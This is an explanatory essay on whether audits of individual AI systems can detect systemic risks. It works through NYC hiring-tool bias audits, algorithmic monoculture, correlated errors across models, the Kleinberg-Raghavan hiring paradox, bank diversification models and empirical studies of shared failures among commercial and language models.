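# Can audits of individual AI systems detect systemic risks such as power concentration?

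## What audits examine and what makes a risk systemic

An AI audit is a formal review of whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets a standard such as a law, an industry norm or the developer's own policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts reviews by a company's own staff as audits, as well as those by independent outsiders.

Some risks arise from many AI systems, firms and users together. Hiring tools bought by different employers may all reject the same people. Two or three companies may come to own the models that everyone else's products run on. A government may use AI to replace the officials whose refusal to cooperate used to limit its power. An auditor who studies one system at a time might get no warning of such risks.

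### What auditors do and what they hand over

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide an auditor's work into verification, which means checking a particular claim, such as the developer's figure for how much computing power went into training, and evaluation, which means measuring something, such as how often a model gives false medical information. They propose that the auditor's report state what was examined, how much confidence the findings deserve, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. The public may get only a redacted version. They also warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

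New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires a much simpler audit, which can be done by hand. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first in the nation to regulate automated hiring tools. The law bars employers from using such a tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rule, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* gives the rule's effective date as July 5, 2023. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor cannot have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or hold a financial interest in either.

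The audit consists of two divisions:

- selection rate = people in a group whom the tool moves forward ÷ people in that group who applied
- impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 10 men and 10 women apply, and the tool advances 5 men and 4 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. A ratio of 1.00 would mean that women and men advance at the same rate. For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

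The auditor repeats this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. In DCWP's worked example, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Native American women have the lowest ratio, 0.789, with 7 of 17 selected. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90, so ratios for small groups are unreliable. The rule lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they explain why. The employer then posts a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios. The rule sets no ratio below which the employer must stop using the tool.

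### From one model to a whole ecosystem

A bias audit examines one product. Reviewers could instead examine something narrower or much broader, and hiring can illustrate the whole range.

| Level | What the reviewer examines | A question at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained program that reads a CV and produces an output | Does the output change when only the applicant's name changes? |
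| Product | The model plus its interface, filters, settings and cut-off score | Do men and women advance at similar rates? |
| Company | All of a firm's models, its computing hardware and its decision-making | Who approves an update before customers get it? |
| Sector | All the employers and vendors in a hiring market | Do the same applicants fail everywhere? |
| Ecosystem | All the models, providers, deployers and users whose decisions affect one another | If one widely used model changes overnight, which employers, lenders and content moderators change with it? |

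A single-system audit assesses a model or a product, while an organisation-level audit covers the whole company. Writers on auditing divide these levels slightly differently. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), for example, separates model-level, system-level and governance-level audits, where "system" means roughly what "product" means in the table. Its reason for going beyond the model is that controls inside a model don't protect against theft of its weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

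Brundage and colleagues extend the argument to the whole company. They worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the whole from a correct finding about a part. For example, an auditor may clear a developer's flagship product without examining an internal tool that has wider permissions. The settings in use may no longer match those tested. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm once other software chains many of its outputs together. The product may have excellent security while the servers that hold the weights do not. Brundage and colleagues propose examining a company's models, systems, hardware and governance together, and stating each finding about a part in relation to the whole.

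If a company can pose risks even when each of its products looks healthy, a sector presumably can too, even when each of its companies looks healthy. But the word "audit" doesn't fit a sector well, because a sector has no management that can open its files to an auditor and no single policy to check it against. The people who study whole sectors are mostly regulators, central banks and academics. Brundage and colleagues do say that auditors who work for several developers can compare them and notice patterns that no one developer could.

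### Four risks that involve many systems

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike. A city has a monoculture if most of its large employers screen CVs with one vendor's tool. Correlated failure means that several systems fail on the same cases, or at the same time, more often than independent systems would. If the tools at five employers all misread a two-year career gap caused by illness, the same mistake leads all five to reject the applicant.

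Monoculture can lead to correlated failure. Employers who share a very accurate hiring tool have a monoculture and few failures, but any that occur will affect the same applicants at every employer. Correlated failure can also occur without monoculture. Hiring tools that judge applicants quite differently will still fail together if their vendors use the same data centre and it loses power.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) defines monoculture more narrowly, as the wide adoption of one central model or platform. It treats separate models that fail in the same way at the same time as another level of risk. For example, financial institutions whose models were trained on similar data may start to trade as a herd when markets come under stress. Under the broader definition, those institutions also have a monoculture. The other two levels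 cover AI inside large platforms, where recommendation systems can create feedback loops, and AI inside public institutions such as the police.

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. It is a risk because it can give those firms power over prices and terms. If nearly all hiring tools run on models from two providers and one doubles its price, the tools' vendors may have little choice but to pay. Market concentration and monoculture often occur together, but not always. For example, thousands of firms could run copies of one free, downloadable model whose developer has little control over what they pay.

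Power concentration is an even broader risk, in which a small group gains economic or political control that others can no longer check. In the political case, a president could replace the soldiers and civil servants who could refuse an illegal order with AI systems that carry it out. Each of those systems might pass a test of whether it reliably does what its operator wants, but that same reliability would remove a check on the president.

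### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. Scholars of the 1930s bank runs described how local bank failures set off failures across the financial system. Kaufman and Scott's definition, which Hacker and colleagues call one of the most cited, concerns breakdowns of an entire system rather than of its parts. EU law on financial supervision similarly defines it as the risk of a disruption to the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy. This is why financial supervisors watch the system as well as each bank. Applied to AI, systemic risk in this sense is the risk that a whole system, such as a market or a public institution, stops working properly.

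The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently. Under the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of businesses that build on a model. Providers of models with such risks have extra duties.

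Under the AI Act, a single very capable model can pose a systemic risk on its own, while ten mediocre models that fail together probably would not, since none of them is among the most advanced. Hacker and colleagues object that finance researchers have for decades studied interactions between components, whereas the Act's definition is based on the components themselves. They also find it odd that a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear, even though its use and the danger it poses have not changed. They would prefer a looser reading of "specific to", under which large-scale discrimination or false information from ordinary models could count, but they concede that the Act's wording and the official guidance favour the narrow one. They object to the Act restricting the definition of systemic risk to the biggest models, though they do not dispute that lawmakers may have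 good practical reasons to put duties only on those models, such as sparing small firms.

Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that arise from how AI changes people's behaviour, the practices of organisations or the structure of society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". They note in their glossary that the AI Act uses the term differently. The Act's definition requires a link to capabilities, so a developer can complete a "systemic risk" assessment under the Act by examining only one of its own models.

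### Three questions about detection

An audit can fail to detect or report a systemic risk for any of three reasons: the risk may not show in the properties of one system, the auditor may lack the data, or the mandate may not let the auditor report the findings.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women, all of whom deserve an interview, apply to two employers that use different screening tools. Each tool advances 40 men and 40 women, so both have an impact ratio of 1.00. If the tools choose the same 80 people, 120 applicants get no interview anywhere. If their choices are unrelated, each applicant has a 0.6 × 0.6 chance of being rejected by both, and only about 72 get no interview. An auditor of either tool would compute the same ratio in both cases. Even a careful audit of one tool can't detect the difference, because it depends on how much the two tools' choices overlap.

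Audits can sometimes detect harm that depends on the setting. Terren (2025) argues in the opinion piece *Beyond Safe Models* that technically sound models do damage through the institutions that deploy them. One example is a hiring system that ranked people lower for having attended women's colleges. An auditor who compared the selection rates of men and women would have had a decent chance of catching this. Terren's other example is recommendation systems that hold users' attention as intended but also amplify polarisation. That harm is harder to find by testing a system against its own specification.

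In DCWP's worked example, the vendor gives the auditor records it collected from several employers, and the rule allows this kind of pooling. When employers share a tool, an auditor with those records and a way to match applicants across employers could count the people whom every employer turned down. For the two different tools above, the auditor would also need the other vendor's records, which the rule does not provide.

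Even if the auditor gets the records and finds the pattern, the client could well be the only one to learn of it. The rule lists what a bias audit must contain "at a minimum", so an auditor may calculate more but doesn't have to, and the summary that the employer must publish has no entry for people rejected everywhere.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper on testing the most advanced models, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) exclude what they call structural risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces. They write that testing a model reveals less about these risks because so much depends on factors outside it. But their list of dangerous capabilities to test for includes political strategy, the skill of planning how an actor could gain and use political influence. A test of one model may therefore reveal a capability that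 could contribute to power concentration without revealing whether anybody is in a position to use it.

Brundage and colleagues also leave structural risks out of their audit design, but mostly to limit the auditors' mandate. They want auditors to concentrate on harms directly linked to something a company did or failed to do, though they do not oppose audits of structural risks or disclosure rules that would help with them. Their auditors would see how a company divides its computing power, read its governance records and interview its staff. With that access, they might learn who inside the company can change a model's instructions without anyone else's consent, which no test of the model would show. A wider mandate could allow them to report this, but it would not help the auditor in the example of the two hiring tools, who would still be examining only one of them.

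## The theory of how individually sound systems fail together

The overlap between different tools' decisions matters more as the number of decision-makers grows. Suppose ten lenders each reject 10% of the applicants who would have repaid the loan. An auditor tests each lender's model and correctly reports an error rate of 10%.

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject one in ten good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, they reject the same people, and one good applicant in ten can't borrow from any of them. Separate audits of each lender would find the same 10% error rate in both cases.

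The reports would also be identical if each lender wrongly rejected a different tenth of the good applicants, so that each of them got one rejection and nine offers. So when ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, the share rejected by all ten can be anywhere from zero to 10%. The average good applicant gets one wrongful rejection whether the rejections are spread out or fall on the same people. When the same person receives the same bad outcome from every decision-maker, researchers call it outcome homogenisation.

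Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, call it a "conjunctive error" when every model gets the same case wrong. They point out that guarantees of accuracy and fairness usually cover one model at a time, although someone looking for a loan faces many.

### Correlation and the effective number of models

Real lenders probably fall between full independence and one shared model. A common measure of how much their errors coincide is the correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

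Suppose that N models each have an error with variance σ², and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ, so that each pair has covariance ρσ². The variance of the average error is the sum of all N variances and all N(N−1) covariances, divided by N²:

- variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the term divided by N but leaves ρσ² unchanged. With ρ = 0.5, going from 10 models to 1,000 reduces the variance of their average only from 0.55σ² to 0.5005σ². If the models were independent, the variance would fall from 0.1σ² to 0.001σ².

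The effective number of independent models is the number of fully independent models whose average would vary as much as that of the correlated models in use. Independent models have an average with variance σ²/N, so the effective number comes from setting σ² divided by that number equal to the variance above:

- effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N−1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Effective number, 10 models | Effective number, 1,000 models | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
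|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So a regulator who counts a thousand separate models in a market may be looking at the equivalent of two independent ones. The ten lenders wrongly reject a good applicant once on average, however correlated their errors are. The standard deviation of the number of wrongful rejections is about 0.9 if the errors are independent, 2.2 if the correlation ρ is 0.5, and 3 if the lenders share a model.

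But the effective number describes averages and doesn't determine how many people are rejected by every lender. Two imaginary markets show how much that count can vary. In both, each lender wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, and the correlation between any two lenders' errors is 0.5.

In one market, all the lenders follow a shared credit score for a random half of the good applicants, and the score wrongly rejects 10% of that half. For the other half, each lender decides independently. About 5% of good applicants get ten rejections, nearly all because of the shared score.

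In the other market, the lenders share nothing, but 2 in 11 good applicants have patchy financial records. Each lender independently rejects 55% of these people and never wrongly rejects anyone else. All ten lenders reject about 1 in 2,200 good applicants, roughly a hundredth of the rate in the market with the shared score. The two markets have the same error rates and pairwise correlations, so telling them apart requires comparing all ten lenders' decisions on the same people.

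Correlated failures can thus arise simply because some people, like the applicants with patchy records, are harder for everyone to assess.

### When a more accurate tool makes hiring worse

In the lending example, sharing a model changes who suffers from the errors but not how many errors each lender makes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing can also lower the average quality of decisions, even without a shock. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that monoculture works well in normal times and fails badly only after a shock, such as a crop disease.

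A simplified version of the model has two firms and three candidates. Ada is worth 10 to either firm, Ben is worth 5 and Cal is worth 0. The firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm uses either its own recruiter's ranking or a vendor's algorithm, which gives every customer the same ranking. Every ranking puts Ben above Cal, and the only possible mistake is to rank Ada last. Recruiters make this mistake 30% of the time, independently of each other, and the algorithm makes it 10% of the time.

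If both firms use the algorithm, they both miss Ada whenever it does, which is 10% of the time. They then hire Ben and Cal, for a total of 5 instead of 15, so the average total is 14.0. If both use recruiters, they miss Ada only when both recruiters overlook her, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. The average total is then slightly higher, at 14.1, even though each recruiter is more likely than the algorithm to miss Ada.

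But neither firm has a reason to stay with its recruiter. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire for each combination of choices.

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses a recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.00 | 7.85 |
| Firm uses a recruiter | 6.85 | 7.05 |

The 6.85 is the mean of 8.5 and 5.2, the average results for a firm that uses a recruiter when it hires before and after a rival that uses the algorithm. When the firm hires first, it gets Ada 70% of the time and Ben 30% of the time, which averages 8.5. When it hires second, it gets Ben if the algorithm found Ada (0.9 × 5 = 4.5) and Ada if the algorithm missed her but the recruiter didn't (0.1 × 0.7 × 10 = 0.7), for an average of 5.2.

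A firm gains by switching to the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore switch and end up with 7.00 each, less than the 7.05 each had with recruiters. The total is highest, at 14.7, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a recruiter. An auditor would correctly report that the algorithm makes a third as many mistakes as a recruiter.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows all traffic. Their general theorem requires two conditions. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still better on average than the next one on that list. A firm that hires second would then rather use a new, independent ranking than take the next candidate on its rival's list. The other is that a firm hiring second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate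 ranking, because more good candidates are left.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a recruiter. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own recruiter, because it wants a fresh ranking. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. But its recruiter would do better against a rival that also used a recruiter, so at this point both firms would be better off if both used recruiters. After a tiny further improvement, each firm strictly prefers the algorithm, even though both would still do better if both used recruiters. In the example with Ada, firms become indifferent when the algorithm overlooks her 12.5% of the time, and the paradox occurs for any rate between 9% and 12.5%. Below 9%, the algorithm is good enough that everyone gains from sharing it.

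The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are mostly small. In a case with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 with recruiters. In another case, the total is about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. The effect depends on the kind of mistakes in the rankings. Under Plackett–Luce, a standard model of ranking, sharing makes no difference. With 15 candidates and a certain type of random error, a firm can do better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest that people might not notice the harm as it happens, because no sudden failure draws attention to it.

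Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) set a limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper and *Monoculture Robust Learning*.) They prove that the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as any equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no firm gains by changing its tool alone.

The argument starts from the people whom firms would hire under the best arrangement. If rivals that move earlier have already hired at least half of this talent at the equilibrium, measured by value, then the equilibrium total is at least half of the best one. Otherwise, more than half of the talent is still available when each firm's turn comes, and firms could get at least half of the best total by switching tools. Since no firm gains by switching at the equilibrium, they must already be doing at least that well.

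The proof permits a loss of up to half, which would still be serious, so it is less reassuring than the small losses in the worked cases. It also assumes that no hire has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for workers who cost more than they produce, and in their model the shared algorithm can turn a positive total into a negative one.

The limit of two also requires each tool to be at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly, wherever the other candidates fall in the ranking. If a biased tool is up to twice as likely to get a pair wrong as right, the limit rises from two to five. If tools can be wrong in arbitrary ways, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. A single-system audit could look for this bias if the auditor had a reliable measure of which candidates were better, and so could help limit the damage from monoculture without measuring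 monoculture itself.

In these models, a firm hires the top available name on its list. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that total welfare can improve drastically if firms instead respond strategically to a shared ranking. For example, a firm that expects its rivals to pursue the top candidate might make its offer to someone lower on the list.

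### Safer banks, riskier banking

Economists found a similar conflict in banking before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, Wagner (2010) argues that diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but a systemic crisis more likely.

Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, restate the model with explicit formulas. Two banks each own a different asset. The assets' values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and s. A bank fails if its holdings are worth less than d, so each bank fails with probability d/s, and both fail with probability (d/s)². If the banks swap half of their holdings, they own identical portfolios, so either both fail, with probability 2(d/s)², or neither does.

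The table applies these formulas to a case where d is a tenth of s.

| Share of assets swapped | A given bank fails | At least one bank fails | Both banks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| A quarter | 2.7% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Half | 2% | 2% | 2% |

An inspector who visited either bank would approve of the swap, since it cuts that bank's risk of failure from 10% to 2%. But the swap also doubles the risk that both banks fail. In this model, neither bank lends to the other or has to sell assets in a falling market, so the joint failures come only from the banks' similarity.

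Whether the swap is a mistake depends on how costly a double failure is. Suppose each failure costs 1 and a double failure adds K for the damage to the wider economy. The expected cost is 0.20 + 0.01K with no swap and 0.04 + 0.02K with a full one. Banning diversification would beat a full swap only if K were more than 16, so the case for a ban is weak. But swapping a quarter beats a full swap once K is more than 2. This fits Wagner's more careful conclusion that full diversification stops being the best choice when systemic crises carry extra costs.

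Cadenas and colleagues accept the mathematics but dispute the policy lesson. They note that banks and regulators often use "value at risk", the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some small, chosen probability. By this measure, diversification usually makes each bank safer at high levels of confidence. To measure risk to the system as a whole, they add the two banks' positions together. If the banks swap equal shares, the total stays the same, and so does the chance of a loss on it, so diversification seems to add no systemic risk.

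This answer isn't convincing, because adding the positions lets one bank's surplus cancel the other's shortfall, as if the banks had merged. Separate banks don't rescue each other automatically, and the total is the same whether one bank is in deep trouble or both are in moderate trouble. Cadenas and colleagues are right that the conclusion depends on the measure, but their measure can't detect the problem Wagner describes.

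Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) examine the conflict from the regulator's side in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. The mix of assets that is safest for a bank can differ from the mix that best protects the system, especially if the regulator cares most about avoiding many failures at once. In the table above, a regulator who graded each bank separately would push both banks towards the half-and-half portfolio.

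### The case that monoculture is mostly harmless

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the usual objections to monoculture fail or are weaker than people think. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, and the new paper doesn't retract its result.

Hedden and Raghavan mainly argue against the objection that monoculture shuts people out, which the philosopher Kathleen Creel has developed with several co-authors. According to this objection, if every firm uses the same algorithm, a person whom one firm rejects will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that jobs are limited. If two firms have one job each and there are three candidates, one person goes without a job whichever tools the firms use. If both firms share a ranking, the runner-up gets a job, because the top candidate can take only one. If the firms use different rankings, someone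 whom both rank second can end up with nothing, because each firm may have a different favourite. The number of people without jobs depends on the number of jobs, which Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect monoculture to change.

The same reply applies to the ten-lender example. It assumes that each lender lends to everyone its model approves, so the lenders make more loans when their errors are independent. Hedden and Raghavan think of credit as roughly limited, like jobs, because lenders have limited money and a person can carry only so much debt. If the money covers only 90% of good applicants, at least 10% will go without a loan under any set of models. The one-in-ten-billion figure is therefore not a forecast of how many people a varied market would leave out.

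But their reply works only where places are scarce. A lender that can raise more money may be glad to approve more good customers. A fraud check or a benefits eligibility test applies a standard that any number of people may be able to pass. In these cases, independent errors would leave fewer people with nothing. Hedden and Raghavan accept the point for goods that aren't exclusive, such as film awards, which several juries can give to the same actor. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

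Even with a fixed number of jobs, it matters who gets them. In the example with Ada, one candidate is left without a job under every arrangement, but the firms lose Ada more often with the shared algorithm than with two recruiters. Hedden and Raghavan accept this kind of loss and call the gap modest, citing the limit Kleinberg and colleagues proved.

The paper finds that the algorithms available determine whether monoculture is more likely than a mixture to exclude a whole social group. If each algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, any monoculture will exclude a group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a monoculture can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance. Auditing each algorithm could help establish which case applies.

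They also make a point in favour of single-system audits. Discrimination is easier to find and fix when every firm follows one algorithm, because its ranking determines the outcome directly. Otherwise, outcomes depend on many rankings and the order in which firms hire. If an auditor knows that all ten lenders use the model under test, they can infer from its 10% error rate that every lender rejects the same 10% of good applicants. The auditor would need to learn the model's market share separately, because no test of the model would reveal it.

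Hedden and Raghavan take objections about information more seriously. In their simulations, firms choose among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each candidate's quality. Firms with independent estimates hire better people than firms that share one equally accurate estimate, but firms that share the average of the independent estimates do best. Monoculture can therefore be better than variety if the single tool combines the separate tools' estimates.

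Correlated errors limit the benefit of pooling. By the effective-number formula, pooling ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 gives less accuracy than pooling two independent ones. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that real evaluators make similar mistakes, which also reduces the benefit of keeping them separate. They also doubt that pooling is always practical, since it could require asking every firm's hiring managers for their opinions, which would defeat the purpose of buying an algorithm.

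The objection they find perhaps the most compelling is that a platform may stop showing a good candidate after a few recruiters scroll past, and never find out that it was wrong. Separate platforms would each have their own chance to discover the person. The paper proves, for a simple model of repeated choice, that separate groups of users are more likely to identify the better of two options over a long enough period than one group that shares all its information. In a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate information again did better than a single shared source, though pooled information led to the best hires. Real platforms do experiment with less familiar options, which weakens the objection.

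Hedden and Raghavan make a good case that monoculture need not leave more people without jobs. Their argument doesn't settle whether auditors could detect the harms that remain, and the paper gives no reason to think that error rates alone would be enough. In its examples of varied markets, an auditor would need every firm's ranking and the order in which the firms hire to work out who ends up jobless.

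### Can developers build independence in?

Cohen and colleagues ask whether a developer with one data set can train several accurate models that rarely fail on the same person. That depends on where the errors come from.

Models trained on the same data can fail together because the data lack examples of some people. Suppose that one good applicant in 1,000 has an unusual history that a model can learn to recognise only from examples. A random sample of 1,000 records will contain no such person about 37% of the time. Every model trained on that sample may then reject all such applicants, even if the developer trains ten models instead of one. The overall error rate hardly changes, because the group is so small. To reduce the chance of missing the group to 1%, the developer needs about 4.6 times as much data, and to reduce it to 0.1%, about 6.9 times as much. Cohen and colleagues prove that,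 in the worst case, the amount of data must grow in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the joint error rate that the developer will accept for a given person.

In other cases, the errors come from chance events in training, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. Training more models on the same data with new random choices can then make it much less likely that all of them get the same person wrong. Cohen and colleagues prove this for methods that are "pointwise replicable", meaning that a new sample of data rarely changes the decision about a given person if the random choices stay the same. Let q be the chance that one model gets this person wrong, which must be under one half, and r the chance that a new sample changes the decision. With probability at least 1 − √r over the sample of data, the chance that k models trained on it are all wrong is at most (2q +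 √r)^k.

If q is 10%, r is 0.01% and there are ten models, this limit is about one in six million. But the theorem allows a 1% chance that the data are bad, in which case the limit doesn't apply, so the overall limit is only about 1%. Methods with a smaller r need far more data. Cohen and colleagues conclude that training each model on a separate sample is usually more efficient. This reduces the joint error to q^k, or one in ten billion for ten models that are each wrong 10% of the time.

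Systems can also fail together because they were built from the same pretrained model. If some starting models are worse than others for a certain person, a lender's choice of starting model raises or lowers that person's risk of error, and lenders who choose the same one raise or lower it together. Cohen and colleagues show that the chance of joint failure is at least as high with a shared starting model as with independently trained ones, even if the average error of each lender's final model is the same in both cases.

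### What follows for single-system audits

Except in special cases, each system's own error rate isn't enough to calculate how often the systems fail together, and better auditors or larger tests don't change this. The same limitation applies to the impact ratios of New York's hiring tools and to each bank's own risk of failure.

Separate error rates do put an upper limit on joint failure. The share of good applicants whom all ten lenders reject can't exceed the share whom the most accurate lender rejects. If one lender wrongly rejects only 0.1% of good applicants, then at most 0.1% get ten rejections, whatever the other nine lenders do. A single very accurate lender could therefore protect many people from being rejected everywhere, as long as it has enough money to lend to them.

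The impossibility also depends on what auditors report, and they could report more. Suppose ten auditors each test one lender's model on the same 10,000 applications from people known to be creditworthy, and record the decision on every application. Each audit still covers only one system. Someone who compared the ten lists would find about 1,000 applicants rejected by all ten lenders if the lenders shared a model, about five in the market where some people have patchy records, and almost certainly none if the errors were fully independent. The auditors would need a common set of test cases that resembles the real applicants, and permission to share the results.

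Auditors could also record which vendor, pretrained model, training data and data centre each lender depends on. These facts can reveal a shared weakness that the test cases don't trigger.

Analyzing the hiring and banking models requires more than lists of decisions. To predict the loss in the Ada example, an analyst would need to know which firms had adopted the algorithm and how their rivals would respond. For Wagner's two banks, the analyst would need both portfolios and an estimate of how the assets behave. An inspector at each bank could supply its portfolio, but someone else would have to combine them.

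## Measurements of shared errors across AI models

Researchers measure how often AI systems fail together by giving many systems the same cases and comparing their answers on each case. The systems nearly always share more errors than they would if their errors were independent. Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap comes from similarities between the systems and how much comes from some cases being hard.

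### Shared training data

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed the first formula for outcome homogenisation:

- homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

If two systems each fail 10% of people and their errors are independent, both will fail the same 1%. If both fail the same 3%, the ratio of observed to expected shared failures is 3.

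They then trained groups of small models on datasets common in fairness research, including 1,000 German credit contracts and a large set of US census records. Each model in a group predicted something different about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. In one version of the experiment, all the models in a group trained on the same records, and in the other, each trained on its own sample.

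The groups of models that shared records usually failed the same people more often, even though error rates in the two versions were almost identical. In the census data, the overlap was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1. Pooling the group-by-group figures from several New York bias audits could therefore still miss the people whom every tool rejects.

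Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects. For photographs of celebrities, models built on the same pretrained model shared fewer failures than models trained only on those photographs. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the pretrained model's much larger training set kept the models built on it from picking up quirks of the celebrity dataset. A list of shared components is therefore a useful warning of shared failures, but it can't replace comparing the models' answers.

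### People whom every commercial system fails

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studied commercial products rather than experimental models. It used records from an earlier project that had tested services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others every year from 2020 to 2022. Three services judged whether a text was positive or negative, three recognised spoken commands, and three named the emotion on a face. The project tested all three services for each task on the same three or four datasets, eleven in all.

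Toups and colleagues recorded which cases each service got wrong. They call a case a "systemic failure" if all three available services get it wrong. They compared the number of systemic failures with the number they would expect if the services failed independently. The table shows three of the datasets, and the independent rate is the product of the three services' error rates.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, in fact |
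|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| FER+ (faces) | 16%, 32%, 32% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

In the WAIMAI dataset, all three services were wrong on the same 780 or so texts out of 12,000. Independent errors would have produced about 36 such texts. The most accurate service got 11% of the texts wrong, and on more than half of those both rivals were wrong too, so switching would not have helped a customer. The pattern held in all eleven datasets.

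Toups and colleagues also checked whether vendors correct these errors when they improve their products. They looked at which errors a service had corrected whenever its accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, only 10% of the corrections were on cases that both rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors the service could have corrected.

Amazon's text service became more accurate on the WAIMAI dataset between 2020 and 2021. It corrected its errors on 78 texts that both rivals got wrong, but made new errors on 78 others that both rivals got wrong, so the number of systemic failures, or texts that all three services got wrong, did not fall. About 65% of its corrections were on texts that both rivals already got right. An audit of Amazon's service alone would have recorded the gain in accuracy, but could not have shown that it failed to reduce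 the number of texts for which customers had no accurate alternative.

Human experts share errors too. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models' did. Replacing people with AI therefore doesn't always make failures more uniform. But the models' overlap varied with skin tone. On the darkest skin, both models failed on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than independent models would have, while on the lightest skin this happened 1.5 points less often than expected. The overlap between the dermatologists' errors did not vary significantly with skin tone.

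### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests can show whether two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, which a count of errors leaves out. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers that two public leaderboards had already collected. Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions.

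When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. These percentages don't measure how often both models are wrong, so they can't be compared with the systemic failure rates in Toups and colleagues' work.

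Models agreed more when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more with one another, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A match that close could point to a shared component, but an auditor with access to only one of the models could not detect the match.

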